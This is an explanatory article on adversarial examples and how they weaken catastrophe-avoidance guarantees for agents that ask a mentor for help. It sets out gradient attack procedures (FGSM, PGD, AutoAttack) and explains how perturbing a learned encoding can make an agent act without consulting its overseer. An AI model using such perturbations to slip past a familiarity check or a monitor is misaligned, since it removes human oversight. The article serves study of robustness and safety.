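# Adversarial examples as evidence against local generalization in deep networks

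## Adversarial examples and the two meanings of local generalization

An adversarial example is an input, usually a photograph, that someone has changed slightly and deliberately to make a neural network give a wrong output. For example, a network correctly labels a picture of a panda, but labels it a wombat after a program adds a pattern too faint for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described such images and named them adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013).

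Adversarial examples matter for security because an attacker can use them to fool a system. They also matter for the theory of safe artificial agents. Some proofs that an agent can avoid irreparable mistakes assume that an action that was safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. This assumption is called local generalization. Adversarial examples look like evidence against it, since the network classifies the two panda pictures differently even though they are nearly identical. How strong this evidence is depends on what "local generalization" means, and researchers have used the term in two ways.

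### A classifier in two dimensions

A classifier is a function that takes d numbers and returns a label. For an image, the numbers are brightness values, usually between 0 and 1. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so its input dimension d is 150,528. A neural network is a function made of many simple layers, and training adjusts the numerical weights in those layers until the network labels a set of examples correctly. If there are two possible labels, the network can compute a score and return one label when the score is positive and the other when it is negative.

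With d = 2 the whole thing fits on graph paper. Take the score

s(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3.15.

The points where the score is zero form a straight line. This line is the decision boundary, and crossing it changes the label. The input (0.5, 0.5) has a score of 0.35, so its label is positive.

How far this input lies from the boundary depends on the norm, which is the measure of the size of a change. The L2 norm is straight-line length, and the shortest change that reaches the boundary under it is (−0.042, −0.056), with length 0.07. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the smallest change that reaches the boundary under it lowers both coordinates by 0.05. The two norms give similar distances in two dimensions, but they can differ much more as d grows. For example, adding 0.01 to every coordinate of the 224 by 224 image is a change of 0.01 in L-infinity and about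 3.9 in L2. A perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change an attacker may make, and it means little unless the norm is specified. Pushing (0.5, 0.5) across the boundary takes an L-infinity budget of more than 0.05, so a budget of 0.06 is enough and 0.04 is not.

The Lipschitz constant of a function, written L, is the largest factor by which the function can magnify a change in its input. For the score above, L is 5 in the L2 norm (the square root of 3² + 4²), so a change of length 0.01 moves the score by at most 0.05. Since the score is 0.35, no change shorter than 0.35 / 5 = 0.07 can flip its sign. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves the general rule that if the score at x has the right sign and a size of at least m, no change smaller than m/L can produce an adversarial example.

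For a straight boundary, the rule gives the exact distance. For a deep network, it can greatly underestimate the distance, because the easy way to bound the constant is to multiply the constants of the layers. Szegedy and colleagues computed bounds for the eight main layers of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is nearly 800,000. A small bound would rule out adversarial examples, but one this large does not show that they exist. A low constant is also not worth having for its own sake, because, as *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints* (Rosca, Weber and colleagues, 2020) points out, a function with the same output for every input is very smooth but not very useful.

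### What counts as an adversarial example

Suppose the correct label is positive whenever x₁ + x₂ is more than 0.8, and negative otherwise. Lowering both coordinates of (0.5, 0.5) by 0.06 gives (0.44, 0.44). The sum is 0.88, so the correct label is still positive, but the score has fallen to −0.07 and the classifier returns negative. This makes (0.44, 0.44) an adversarial example. Lowering both coordinates by 0.11 instead reduces the sum to 0.78. The classifier again returns negative, which is now the correct label.

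The formal definition in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* captures this difference. Write g(x) for the true label, meaning the one a person would give, and h(x) for the classifier's label. Then x′ is an adversarial example to x within budget ε if

- ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,
- g(x′) = g(x), and
- h(x) = g(x) but h(x′) ≠ g(x′).

Many authors drop the middle condition. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) gives a definition that requires only a correct label at x and a different label somewhere within the budget, and describes it as often the most intuitive and widely accepted. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) lists three versions in common use, in which the prediction at x′ differs from the prediction at x, from the true label of x, or from the true label of x′. The point (0.39, 0.39) above is an adversarial example under the first two versions but not the third. The third is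 the one that matters for correctness, but researchers can seldom measure it because nobody has labeled the altered inputs.

The looser definitions can mislead. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) gives a one-dimensional case in which a positive example is at 0 and every negative example is at ε. A threshold halfway between them classifies every example correctly, but under a loose definition no classifier could withstand a change of size ε, because that change turns a positive example into a genuine negative one.

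This worry is small for the image datasets that researchers normally use. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the L-infinity distance from each training image to the nearest training image with a different label. In CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, the smallest such distance was 0.212, while experiments usually allow changes of up to 0.031. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, the smallest distance was 0.737 and the usual limit is 0.1. The margin was narrowest for SVHN, a set of house numbers, where the smallest distance was 0.094 and the limit is 0.031, after three duplicate or very noisy images were removed. In all three datasets, a change within the limit moves a training image less than halfway to the nearest one with a different label.

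A classifier can also err by being too stable, so stability is not the same as correctness. In the two-dimensional example, moving the input from (0, 0.81) to (0, 0.79) changes the correct label from positive to negative, but the classifier still returns positive. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls such inputs invariance-based adversarial examples and treats them as the complement of ordinary adversarial examples.

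Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, notes that the field has no standard definition of "adversarial example" and prefers a much broader one, which covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, however large the change and whether or not the attack succeeds. Only the narrow sense, limited to small changes, bears on local generalization, because a large change moves the input out of the neighborhood.

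### Two uses of one phrase

Szegedy and colleagues took the phrase from a debate about why deep networks work. An earlier argument held that a stack of layers lets a network generalize non-locally. It can label inputs that lie far, in pixel terms, from anything in its training data, such as a known object seen from a new angle. This argument takes the easier case for granted, namely that the network is right in the immediate surroundings of its training examples. That easier case is what they meant by local generalization. In their wording, the network gives the correct class a high probability at every point within a small radius of a training input. As a condition on the label, it reads

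h(x + r) = g(x) for every change r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε,

where x is a familiar input. Call this *local generalization of decisions*. A single adversarial example within the budget makes it false at x. Szegedy and colleagues found one for every image they tried, and concluded that "the smoothness assumption that underlies many kernel methods does not hold" for deep networks. (Kernel methods are an older family of techniques that predict by comparing a new input with stored ones.)

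The other use comes from Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. They study an agent that meets one situation after another and must choose an action in each. Write μ(x, a) for the probability that action a in situation x avoids catastrophe, by which they mean any irreparable harm. The agent cannot find out which actions are dangerous by trying them. It can ask a mentor, a supervisor who shows the action m(x) to take in the current situation. To become less dependent on the mentor it has to reuse old answers in new situations, and Plaut and colleagues assume that this is nearly safe when the situations are close. There is some constant L such that, for all situations x and x′,

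|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

The first term is the chance of staying safe in x by taking the mentor's action for x, and the second is the chance of staying safe in x by taking the action the mentor showed in x′. If L is 0.5 and the two situations are 0.02 apart, using the action from x′ adds at most one percentage point of risk. We can call this property *local generalization of risk*. The paper's algorithm, which asks for help in unfamiliar situations, depends on it.

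This inequality involves the world's probabilities μ, the mentor's actions m(x), and a distance that depends on how someone has chosen to encode situations as numbers. It does not involve a network. It is also a matter of degree, since the mentor may act differently in two neighboring situations if taking the wrong one of the two actions would do little harm there. Local generalization of decisions is stricter and fails if the label is wrong anywhere in the neighborhood.

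Plaut and colleagues show in an appendix that their assumption holds if danger changes gradually between situations and the mentor is competent. More precisely, suppose that the safety of each fixed action changes by at most L times the distance between situations, and that the mentor always picks the safest action. Then local generalization of risk holds with constant 2L. To see why, take two situations x and x′ a distance D apart, and use the mentor's action from x′, m(x′), in x. It is at most LD less safe in x than in x′. In x′ it is the safest action, so it is at least as safe there as m(x). And m(x) is at most LD less safe in x′ than in x. Using m(x′) instead of m(x) in x therefore loses at most 2LD in safety. (One sentence in the main text of the 2024 version has the implication backwards.) These conditions are not necessary, because if the mentor takes the same action everywhere, borrowing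 it loses no safety, however abruptly the danger of the other actions changes.

### Either can hold while the other fails

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the assumption with X-ray spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. Their example can be extended to show that one of the two properties can hold without the other. In the extended example, a situation is a single number, the size of the spot in millimeters. The possible actions are to order a biopsy or to send the patient home, and the mentor is a doctor.

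Suppose first that every spot between 2 and 4 mm needs a biopsy, that the doctor always orders one, and that sending the patient home does irreparable harm 30% of the time. Copying the doctor's action from any nearby case means ordering a biopsy, so copying adds no risk and local generalization of risk holds for any L. Now suppose a network trained on the doctor's decisions returns "biopsy" at 3 mm and "send home" at 3.04 mm. Local generalization of decisions has failed, and a patient with a 3.04 mm spot who relies on the network runs a 30% risk of irreparable harm. An agent that copied the doctor's decision from the 3 mm case would have ordered the biopsy and avoided that risk.

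Local generalization of risk can fail even when the network is not at fault. Suppose spots up to 3 mm are harmless and the doctor sends those patients home. Above 3 mm, going home does irreparable harm 30% of the time, so the doctor orders a biopsy. Sending home a patient with a 3.1 mm spot, as the doctor would at 3 mm, adds 0.3 to the risk over a distance of 0.1, so L must be at least 3. For a spot of 3.001 mm, L must be at least 300. No finite constant covers every case, so the property fails. Yet a network that has learned the doctor's rule exactly, from patients with spots of 2.5 and 3.5 mm, gives the right answer everywhere within 0.4 mm of either size.

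Plaut and colleagues have a reply to such cases. If danger really jumps at 3 mm, then spots of 3 and 3.1 mm are not similar, and a better encoding would not place them close together. In the example, adding a second coordinate that is 0 up to 3 mm and 1 above puts any two patients who need different treatment at least 1 apart, so L = 0.3 suffices. The reply is fair, but whoever builds the better encoding must already know something about where the danger lies.

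Measurements by Yang and colleagues show the same separation of the two properties in real data. No two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are closer than 0.212 in L-infinity distance. If we treat an image's correct label as the mentor's action and any wrong label as certain catastrophe, the harshest possible case, then local generalization of risk holds among these images with L = 1/0.212, or about 4.7. The same constant works for L2 distances, which are never smaller. This is a weak assurance, because beyond a distance of 0.212 the inequality permits a risk of one. But the constant is finite, even though researchers routinely produce adversarial examples on this dataset with changes of 0.031.

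The images themselves also don't force the networks to fail. Yang and colleagues prove that if examples of different classes are always at least 2r apart, then a classifier that assigns each point to the nearest class is correct out to a distance r around every example. But a limited sample may not be enough to learn such a classifier. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any size of dataset there is a family of two-class problems with three properties. First, a classifier exists that is always right even under attack. Second, a learning algorithm can find a simple classifier that is always right on ordinary inputs. Third, every learning algorithm, averaged over the family, ends up less than 51% accurate under attack, barely better than chance. These problems are artificial, but they show that a network can lack local generalization of decisions because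 of what the data left undetermined, even when a perfectly robust classifier exists.

An adversarial example is therefore evidence primarily about a learned function, and local generalization of risk does not involve one. But an agent that relies on the assumption has to know how far its current situation is from those in which the mentor has already answered. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs these distances to be perfect. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which is still an open problem. If a neural network supplies the encoding or the detector, the agent depends on a learned function after all. What can the failure of local generalization of decisions then show about local generalization of risk?

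## How guarantees against catastrophe rely on local generalization

An unstable network can undermine a safety guarantee only if the guarantee depends on that network. The agent that asks a mentor for help relies on local generalization of risk in one of its parts, the rule for deciding when a situation is familiar enough to act without asking.

### An agent that asks for help

The agent needs a mentor because trial and error cannot rule out irreparable mistakes. Suppose an agent faces two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to none. It has seen nothing that distinguishes them, so it can only guess. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

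The agent acts for T steps and has two goals. The first is to be nearly as safe over the whole run as the mentor would have been in the same situations. The second is to become self-sufficient, meaning that the share of steps on which it asks for help shrinks toward zero as T grows. The mentor's answers are its only feedback, and it never observes how risky an action was.

The agent has a default policy, which is a rule that proposes an action in any situation. It also keeps records, each consisting of a situation in which it asked for help and the action the mentor took there. Each step goes as follows:

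1. The default policy proposes an action for the current situation.
2. The agent looks through its records for situations where the mentor took that same action, and finds the distance to the nearest one.
3. If this distance is at most τ (tau), the familiarity threshold, the agent takes the proposed action.
4. Otherwise it asks the mentor, takes the action the mentor shows, and adds a new record.

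The agent also asks routine questions at random steps and uses the answers to improve the default policy.

Suppose the agent drives a warehouse vehicle and a situation consists of two numbers between 0 and 1, the vehicle's speed and its distance from the nearest person. The agent has two records. At (0.50, 0.30) the mentor braked, and at (0.20, 0.80) the mentor drove on. The threshold is 0.01 and the vehicle is now at (0.503, 0.304). If the default policy proposes braking, the nearest record of braking is 0.005 away, so the agent brakes without asking the mentor. If the default policy proposes driving on, the nearest record of driving on is about 0.58 away, so the agent asks. The braking record is still very close, but it doesn't count because it supports a different action.

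### How the bound works

The default policy makes a mistake when it proposes an action other than the one the mentor would take. If it makes no mistake, the agent takes the mentor's action whether or not it asks the mentor. If it makes a mistake and the agent asks, the agent still takes the mentor's action. So risk can increase only when the default policy makes a mistake and the agent follows the policy without asking.

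In that case the agent must have found a record of some situation x′, within τ of the current situation x, where the mentor took the proposed action. The proposed action is therefore m(x′), and local generalization of risk gives

μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′)) ≤ L‖x − x′‖ ≤ Lτ.

So each mistake adds at most Lτ to the risk on that step, and M mistakes add at most

L × τ × M

over the whole run. This is also a limit on how much likelier the agent is than the mentor to cause a catastrophe at some point, because adding up the risks of separate steps can only overstate the total. If L is 0.5, τ is 0.01 and the default policy makes 20 mistakes, the agent's chance of catastrophe is at most ten percentage points higher than the mentor's.

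Local generalization keeps each mistake cheap, but it does not make mistakes rare. For that, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor follows some rule from a known set of rules, and that this set is simple enough to learn. They measure its complexity by its VC dimension, here written v, which is the largest number of situations that the rules can label in every possible way. They also assume a smooth adversary, meaning that the source of situations cannot concentrate too heavily on any small set (the parameter κ says how heavily). Ignoring constant factors, the expected number of mistakes is then at most

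T^(1/(2d+2)) × (v log T + 1/κ).

They set τ to T^(−1/(d+1)). Multiplying the two gives a limit on the added risk of

L × T^(−1/(2d+2)) × (v log T + 1/κ),

which goes to zero as T grows. This is a comparison between runs of different lengths, since the agent chooses its threshold according to T. Within a single run, the limit only rises as mistakes accumulate.

If situations can be arbitrary, the same bound holds without the 1/κ term, but the set of rules must have a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of complexity. Even rules that take one action below a cutoff on a line and another above it fail this condition.

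Plaut and colleagues also extend the result from safety to reward. In an environment where actions can have permanent effects, the agent's total reward falls short of the mentor's by at most about T times the limit on added risk, so the average shortfall per step goes to zero. The proof applies the same inequality to the probability of ending up in any given set of situations. The reward guarantee therefore also requires a version of local generalization, applied to what happens after an action.

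### What goes wrong without the assumption

In their earlier paper, Plaut and colleagues prove that no algorithm can give such a guarantee without assuming local generalization or a substitute for it. In their counterexample, situations are random numbers between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The mentor takes action 1 inside one short hidden interval and action 0 everywhere else. Any departure from the mentor's choice causes a catastrophe.

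Suppose the run lasts a million steps, the agent can ask at most 1,000 questions, and the line is divided into about 31,600 equal sections, one of which is the hidden interval. The questions fall in at most 1,000 sections, so the chance that any of them lands in the hidden one is about 3%. But the agent will almost certainly visit the hidden section, since it visits each section about 32 times on average. If it always takes action 0 in sections where it has not asked, it will be wrong in the hidden one. If it ever takes action 1 in such a section, it is almost certainly wrong, because that section is unlikely to be the hidden one. Either way, the agent causes a catastrophe with a probability of about 97%, while the mentor never does.

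The mentor's rule in this example is easy to learn in the usual sense, since its VC dimension is only 2. A standard learner would soon have a low error rate, but here a single error is catastrophic. Local generalization fails at the edges of the hidden interval, where an arbitrarily small step can turn copying the mentor's earlier action from harmless to certainly catastrophic.

The proof concerns guarantees that must hold in every environment, so it does not rule out other assumptions. Plaut and colleagues mention Bayesian inference, in which the agent starts with probabilities for the ways the world might work and updates them. They avoided it because the calculations are often infeasible.

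Local generalization is not enough by itself either. Plaut and colleagues prove this with a mentor whose correct action can differ from section to section without any pattern. The wrong action adds no risk of catastrophe at the edges of a section and a risk of L/(2f) in the middle, where f is the number of sections, so local generalization holds. With L = 1 and the same numbers as before, a wrong guess adds an average risk of only about 8 in a million. But the agent has to guess in nearly every section and is wrong in about half of them, which makes roughly 480,000 wrong steps and leaves it about a 2% chance of finishing the run without a catastrophe. The guarantee therefore needs local generalization to limit the risk from each mistake and a learnable mentor to limit the number of mistakes.

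### The cost of dimension

The threshold depends heavily on the number of coordinates d in the encoding of a situation. For a run of one million steps, the formulas give these values:

| Dimension d | Threshold τ | Share of steps with a routine question |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.28 | 53% |
| 3,072 | 0.996 | 99.8% |

The last row uses the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image, which has 32 by 32 pixels with three color values each. Longer runs hardly help at this dimension. Reducing the threshold to 0.5 would take about 10^925 steps.

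The agent asks further questions in unfamiliar situations. If it asks even though the default policy proposes the right action, then no record with that action lies within τ. All such questions with the same answer are therefore more than τ apart, and only a limited number of points that far apart fit in a bounded region. In two dimensions, if no two situations are more than 1 apart, Plaut and colleagues' argument allows at most 30,000 of these questions for each action. With two actions and 100,000 routine questions, the agent asks on roughly one step in six.

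This argument gives no useful limit in 3,072 dimensions. The number of points that fit grows as the 3,072nd power of the region's width, so widening the region from 1 to 1.01 multiplies the limit by about 19 trillion. The space of possible CIFAR-10 images is about 55 wide from corner to corner. An agent that measured distance in raw pixels might ask for help at every step, which would be safe but defeat the purpose.

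The limit on added risk is also weak for realistic numbers of steps. Even in two dimensions, with v and κ both equal to 1 and constant factors ignored, it is about 1.5L after a million steps. A limit above 1 excludes nothing, so the result is informative here only if L is fairly small. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds barely improve with T when the dimension is large. They suggest giving the agent a set of recorded situations at the start, so that it need not ask questions across the whole space.

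A more compact encoding would also help, because the dimension that matters is the encoding's. A camera image, for example, might reduce to a few numbers that matter for safety. But the obvious way to compute those numbers from the image is with a neural network.

### Where a neural network can enter

The argument for the bound depends on three things that a network might affect: the facts about the world and the mentor, the default policy, and the calculation of distance. Adversarial examples have different consequences for each.

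If the mentor is a person, neither the world nor the mentor involves a network. Fooling an image classifier does not change how dangerous it is to drive toward someone. This changes if a second AI system replaces the mentor. Plaut points out in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that an AI supervisor may itself fail in unfamiliar situations, which brings back the original problem.

Suppose the default policy is a network that proposes braking at (0.50, 0.30) but, because of an adversarial change, proposes driving on at (0.503, 0.304). If the agent calculates distances exactly, it finds no nearby record of the mentor driving on, so it asks the mentor. The network's instability leads to an extra question but adds no risk. Each step's added risk is at most Lτ whatever the default policy proposes, even if an attacker chooses the proposals.

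But the questions can add up. When the mentor brakes, the agent records "brake", which doesn't make driving on look any more familiar. If the network makes the same bad proposal next time, the agent has to ask again, and this can repeat in the same spot until a routine question leads the network to correct itself. Plaut and colleagues' bound on the number of questions depends on the number of mistakes, M, so it no longer caps the questions if M can grow without limit.

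The limit on total risk is lost too. Near the border between situations where the mentor brakes and situations where the mentor drives on, the agent may have records of both actions within τ, so it can make a mistake without asking the mentor. With L = 0.5 and τ = 0.01, each such mistake adds at most half a percentage point of risk, but after 200 of them the limit on the total reaches 100%. The proof avoids this by using a default policy with a proven limit on its mistakes. One such policy takes a weighted vote among a finite set of rules that approximates all the rules the mentor might be following, and lowers the weight of any rule that disagrees with the mentor. Plaut and colleagues say that finding this set takes a lot of computation and that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. A network trained in the ordinary way has no such proven limit on its mistakes.

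So if distances are exact, an unstable default policy leads to extra questions and possibly to many small risks, but it cannot cause a large risk on any single step if Lτ is small.

Suppose that a network encodes each camera image as a list of numbers, and the agent measures distances between these lists. A small change to the image can move its encoding far away, so that a familiar situation looks unfamiliar and the agent asks an unnecessary question. A change can also move the encoding of a dangerous situation next to that of a safe one, so that the agent finds a record that seems to support the proposed action and does not ask.

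The second kind of error removes the protection. The proof limits the added risk to L times the true distance to the record, but the agent knows only the calculated distance. If L is 0.5, the calculated distance is 0.005, and the true distance is 1.5, a mistake can add as much as 0.75 to the risk of a single step, instead of 0.0025. The agent also doesn't ask a question, because its rule for asking depends on the calculated distance.

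Small errors in the calculated distance matter too. If the distance can be too short by at most e, each mistake can add as much as L(τ + e) to the risk. The agent can make τ smaller for longer runs, but e may stay the same. If it does, then since the limit M on the number of mistakes grows with T, so does the term LeM, and the argument no longer shows that the total added risk goes to zero.

Defining similarity as distance in the network's own encoding rules out errors in calculating it, because the distances are exact by definition. But the guarantee must then assume that local generalization of risk holds in that encoding. This assumption is false if the network places two situations close together when copying the mentor's action from one to the other would be dangerous.

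Plaut and colleagues require less than a complete encoding. The agent needs to know the distance to the nearest relevant record, but not L. Some detector of unfamiliar inputs might supply that distance, but Plaut calls the requirement of perfect distances unrealistic. Plaut also considers it an open question whether standard detectors in effect measure distance in a suitable space.

An experiment that Plaut describes gives reason for doubt. It used CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it. They then tested various methods for deciding when the agent should hand control to an expert. Two established kinds of detector did no better than asking for help at random, while a simple rule that asked whenever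 the network gave no action a high probability did better. Plaut suggests that the change, a small yellow object in a new place, is subtler than those that detectors usually face. This is only one game, and no one was trying to fool the detectors, but it shows that a learned measure of familiarity can miss a change that makes the agent fail.

### Abstaining instead of asking

A mentor is not always available. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) replace the mentor with the option of doing nothing. In each situation, the agent either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits by running a policy it learned earlier. The reward for committing is at most 1 but has no lower limit. If the agent abstains, it does not find out what reward committing would have earned.

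The origin, where all coordinates are zero, represents a completely familiar situation. The guarantee assumes that committing there earns a positive reward and that the reward for committing has a finite Lipschitz constant L. Committing at a distance r from the origin can therefore lose at most Lr, so the agent knows in advance how bad an experiment could be and can experiment only where that loss would be acceptable.

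Their algorithm draws a trusted region around the origin with a radius of ln T, which is about 13.8 for a million steps, and divides it into small cubes. The agent always abstains outside the region. It commits in each cube until the results there show that committing loses on average, even after allowing for noise and for variation within the cube. From then on it abstains in that cube.

Liaw and Plaut prove that if situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the average loss per step, relative to always making the better choice, goes to zero as T grows. But the total loss can grow almost as fast as T. The bound on the part from the trusted region grows as T^((d+1)/(d+2)) multiplied by (ln T)^(d+1). With d = 2, L = 1, no noise and constant factors ignored, the bound is about 83 million after a million steps, whereas an agent that always abstained would lose at most one million.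 The bound falls below the always-abstaining agent's maximum loss only after about 10^20 steps.

An agent that always commits on the first step can have an infinite expected loss if extreme situations are common enough that the average distance from the origin is infinite. But if every situation lies at distance T, no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee that the average loss goes to zero. This is because testing the policy once might cause a loss of about LT, while never testing it might mean giving up a reward of 1 at every step.

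Removing the mentor makes the agent more dependent on its network in two ways. It needs L and the noise level to decide when to stop committing in a cube, whereas the agent that asks for help needs neither. More importantly, the Lipschitz assumption now applies to the reward of the agent's *own* policy. Suppose the policy is a network that brakes at (0.50, 0.30), for a reward of 1, but drives on at (0.503, 0.304), for a reward of −100. The reward falls by 101 over a distance of 0.005, so L must be at least 20,200. If the decision boundary is sharp, the same fall can occur over an arbitrarily short distance, so no finite L is large enough.

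An adversarial example can therefore break this assumption directly whenever the two actions have very different consequences. The algorithm is also unlikely to detect the problem, because it evaluates each cube by its average result. A cube could be safe almost everywhere but contain a tiny pocket where the policy fails badly. After many good results, the agent keeps committing in that cube, and the policy fails each time a new situation falls inside the pocket.

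## How small a worst-case change flips a network's decision

Researchers can measure how close such pockets of failure lie to ordinary inputs by searching for the smallest change that flips a network's decision.

### The first measurements

Szegedy and colleagues set up this search as a minimization. Given an image x and a wrong label l, the task is to find the change r that

minimizes ‖r‖₂, subject to h(x + r) = l and every coordinate of x + r lying between 0 and 1.

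The condition on the coordinates ensures that the result is still a valid image. An exact solution is too hard to compute for a deep network, so they minimized c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) instead. The loss is large when the network gives the label l a low probability, and a larger c makes the search favor smaller changes. They adjusted c to find a small change that still produced the wrong label. A smaller change than the one found may exist, so this method can make a network look more stable than it is, but not less.

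For the handwritten digits of MNIST, the size of a change is the root-mean-square change per pixel. Two small networks with error rates below 2% on new digits got every training image wrong after changes chosen to cause errors, which averaged 0.058 and 0.065. The direction of a change mattered far more than its size. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is a larger change, but it caused no errors on the same images, and even noise of 0.3 caused errors on only 4 to 5% of them.

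Even smaller changes flipped AlexNet's decisions. For 64 randomly chosen photographs, Szegedy and colleagues found changes that made the network label every one an ostrich. The changes averaged 0.0065 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, or less than two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. For a 224 by 224 color image, this is an L2 length of about 2.5.

The smallest changes that fool one network mostly don't fool others, but slightly larger ones often do. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves, then trained two networks on one half and a third on the other. The smallest changes that fooled a network trained on one half caused errors on 5 to 8% of test images in networks trained on the other, compared with about 2% for unaltered images. When they enlarged the same changes to 0.1, the error rate rose to between 22% and 50%, while random noise of that size left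 it below 3%. An agent that used a second network as a check would therefore get less protection than from a truly independent check.

### What the layer bounds rule out

The AlexNet attack shows that a change of length 2.5 is typically enough. A Lipschitz bound works from the other side, by giving a length that is not enough. For AlexNet, the product of the layer bounds mentioned earlier is

2.75 × 10 × 7 × 7.5 × 11 × 3.12 × 4 × 4 ≈ 793,000.

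By this figure, a change of length 0.001 could move the network's output by as much as 793. But a large product does not show that a network is unstable, because multiplying the constants assumes that the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most, which need not be true. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 10, so the product is 100. But the two layers together return every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1.

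If the network's outputs have a Lipschitz constant of L, the lead of one label's score over another can shrink by at most √2 × L times the length of the change. If the correct label led by 10 and L were 2, no change shorter than about 3.5 could flip the decision, which would rule out a typical ostrich image. With AlexNet's product of 793,000 as L, the guarantee covers only changes shorter than about 0.000009, even with the normalization layers left out. For lengths between 0.000009 and 2.5, neither the bound nor the attack establishes whether a change can flip the decision. Better attacks and proofs of stability can narrow that range.

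### How attacks measure stability

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of attack. One searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, as Szegedy and colleagues did. The other fixes a perturbation budget ε and searches within it for the change that most increases the loss for the correct label. Leaderboards use a fixed budget, which gives a single percentage for comparing networks.

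The simplest attack of this kind takes one step. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss rises as each coordinate of the input increases. The attack moves every coordinate by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss at x).

In the two-dimensional example, the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3.15 falls when either coordinate falls, so the attack lowers both. With an L-infinity budget of 0.06, it moves (0.5, 0.5) to (0.44, 0.44), the adversarial example described earlier. When the boundary is straight, no other change within the same budget lowers the score more. In a deep network, the gradient can change along the way, so a single large step may not reach an adversarial example.

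Projected gradient descent takes many small steps instead. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe the usual procedure for CIFAR-10:

1. Start from a random change within the budget of 8/255, or about 0.031.
2. Compute the gradient at the altered image and move each coordinate by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
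3. Cut back any coordinate that has now changed by more than 8/255.
4. Repeat the last two steps, for example ten times.

AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent with different losses, the third looks for the nearest point on the decision boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients. A network's robust accuracy at a given perturbation budget is the share of test images it labels correctly under all four attacks.

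This figure is only an upper limit because a stronger attack might succeed where AutoAttack fails, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists, and checking every possible change is infeasible. Even if each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 coordinates could only rise or fall by the full budget, there would be about 10^925 altered versions to test.

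Defensive distillation, a well-known defense against adversarial examples, trains a second network to reproduce the probabilities that a first one outputs. In early tests it reduced the success rate of attacks from about 95% to 0.5%, but in 2016 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner designed attacks that succeeded against it every time. The defense had made the gradients too small for the earlier attacks to follow, but it had not removed the adversarial examples.

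### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training is the most widely used defense. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training examples small. Adversarial training puts an attack inside that search:

minimize over θ the average of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(h_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where h_θ is the network with weights θ, and y is the correct label of x. In practice, a program attacks each batch of training images, adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images, and moves on to the next batch. It has to run the attack again each time, because the weights have changed. The inner maximum is only as good as the attack that approximates it, so the procedure guarantees nothing about changes that the attack misses.

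Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that each round of training with ten-step attacks takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary round. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reduced the computation by training mostly on shrunken images with weak attacks, then briefly on full-size images with stronger ones. They estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much computation.

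Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones, matching the architecture where possible. On average, the adversarially trained networks were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a budget of 4/255. The gap was 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, but many of those comparisons used a related architecture. It was 14 points when the architectures matched exactly.

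In the founding experiments, Szegedy and colleagues mixed adversarial examples into the training of a small digit-recognition network and got its test error below 1.2%, slightly better than other methods achieved. But when they penalized large weights to make simple linear classifiers more stable, the smallest change that flipped a decision grew from 0.062 to 0.14, while the test error rose from 7.4% to 20%.

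### How many inputs have a stable neighborhood

Ordinary training gives a network almost no stability against changes of the size researchers normally test. Salvatore and colleagues cite a standard image classifier that labels 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but its accuracy falls to 0% under worst-case changes of up to 8/255 of the full range in each pixel value.

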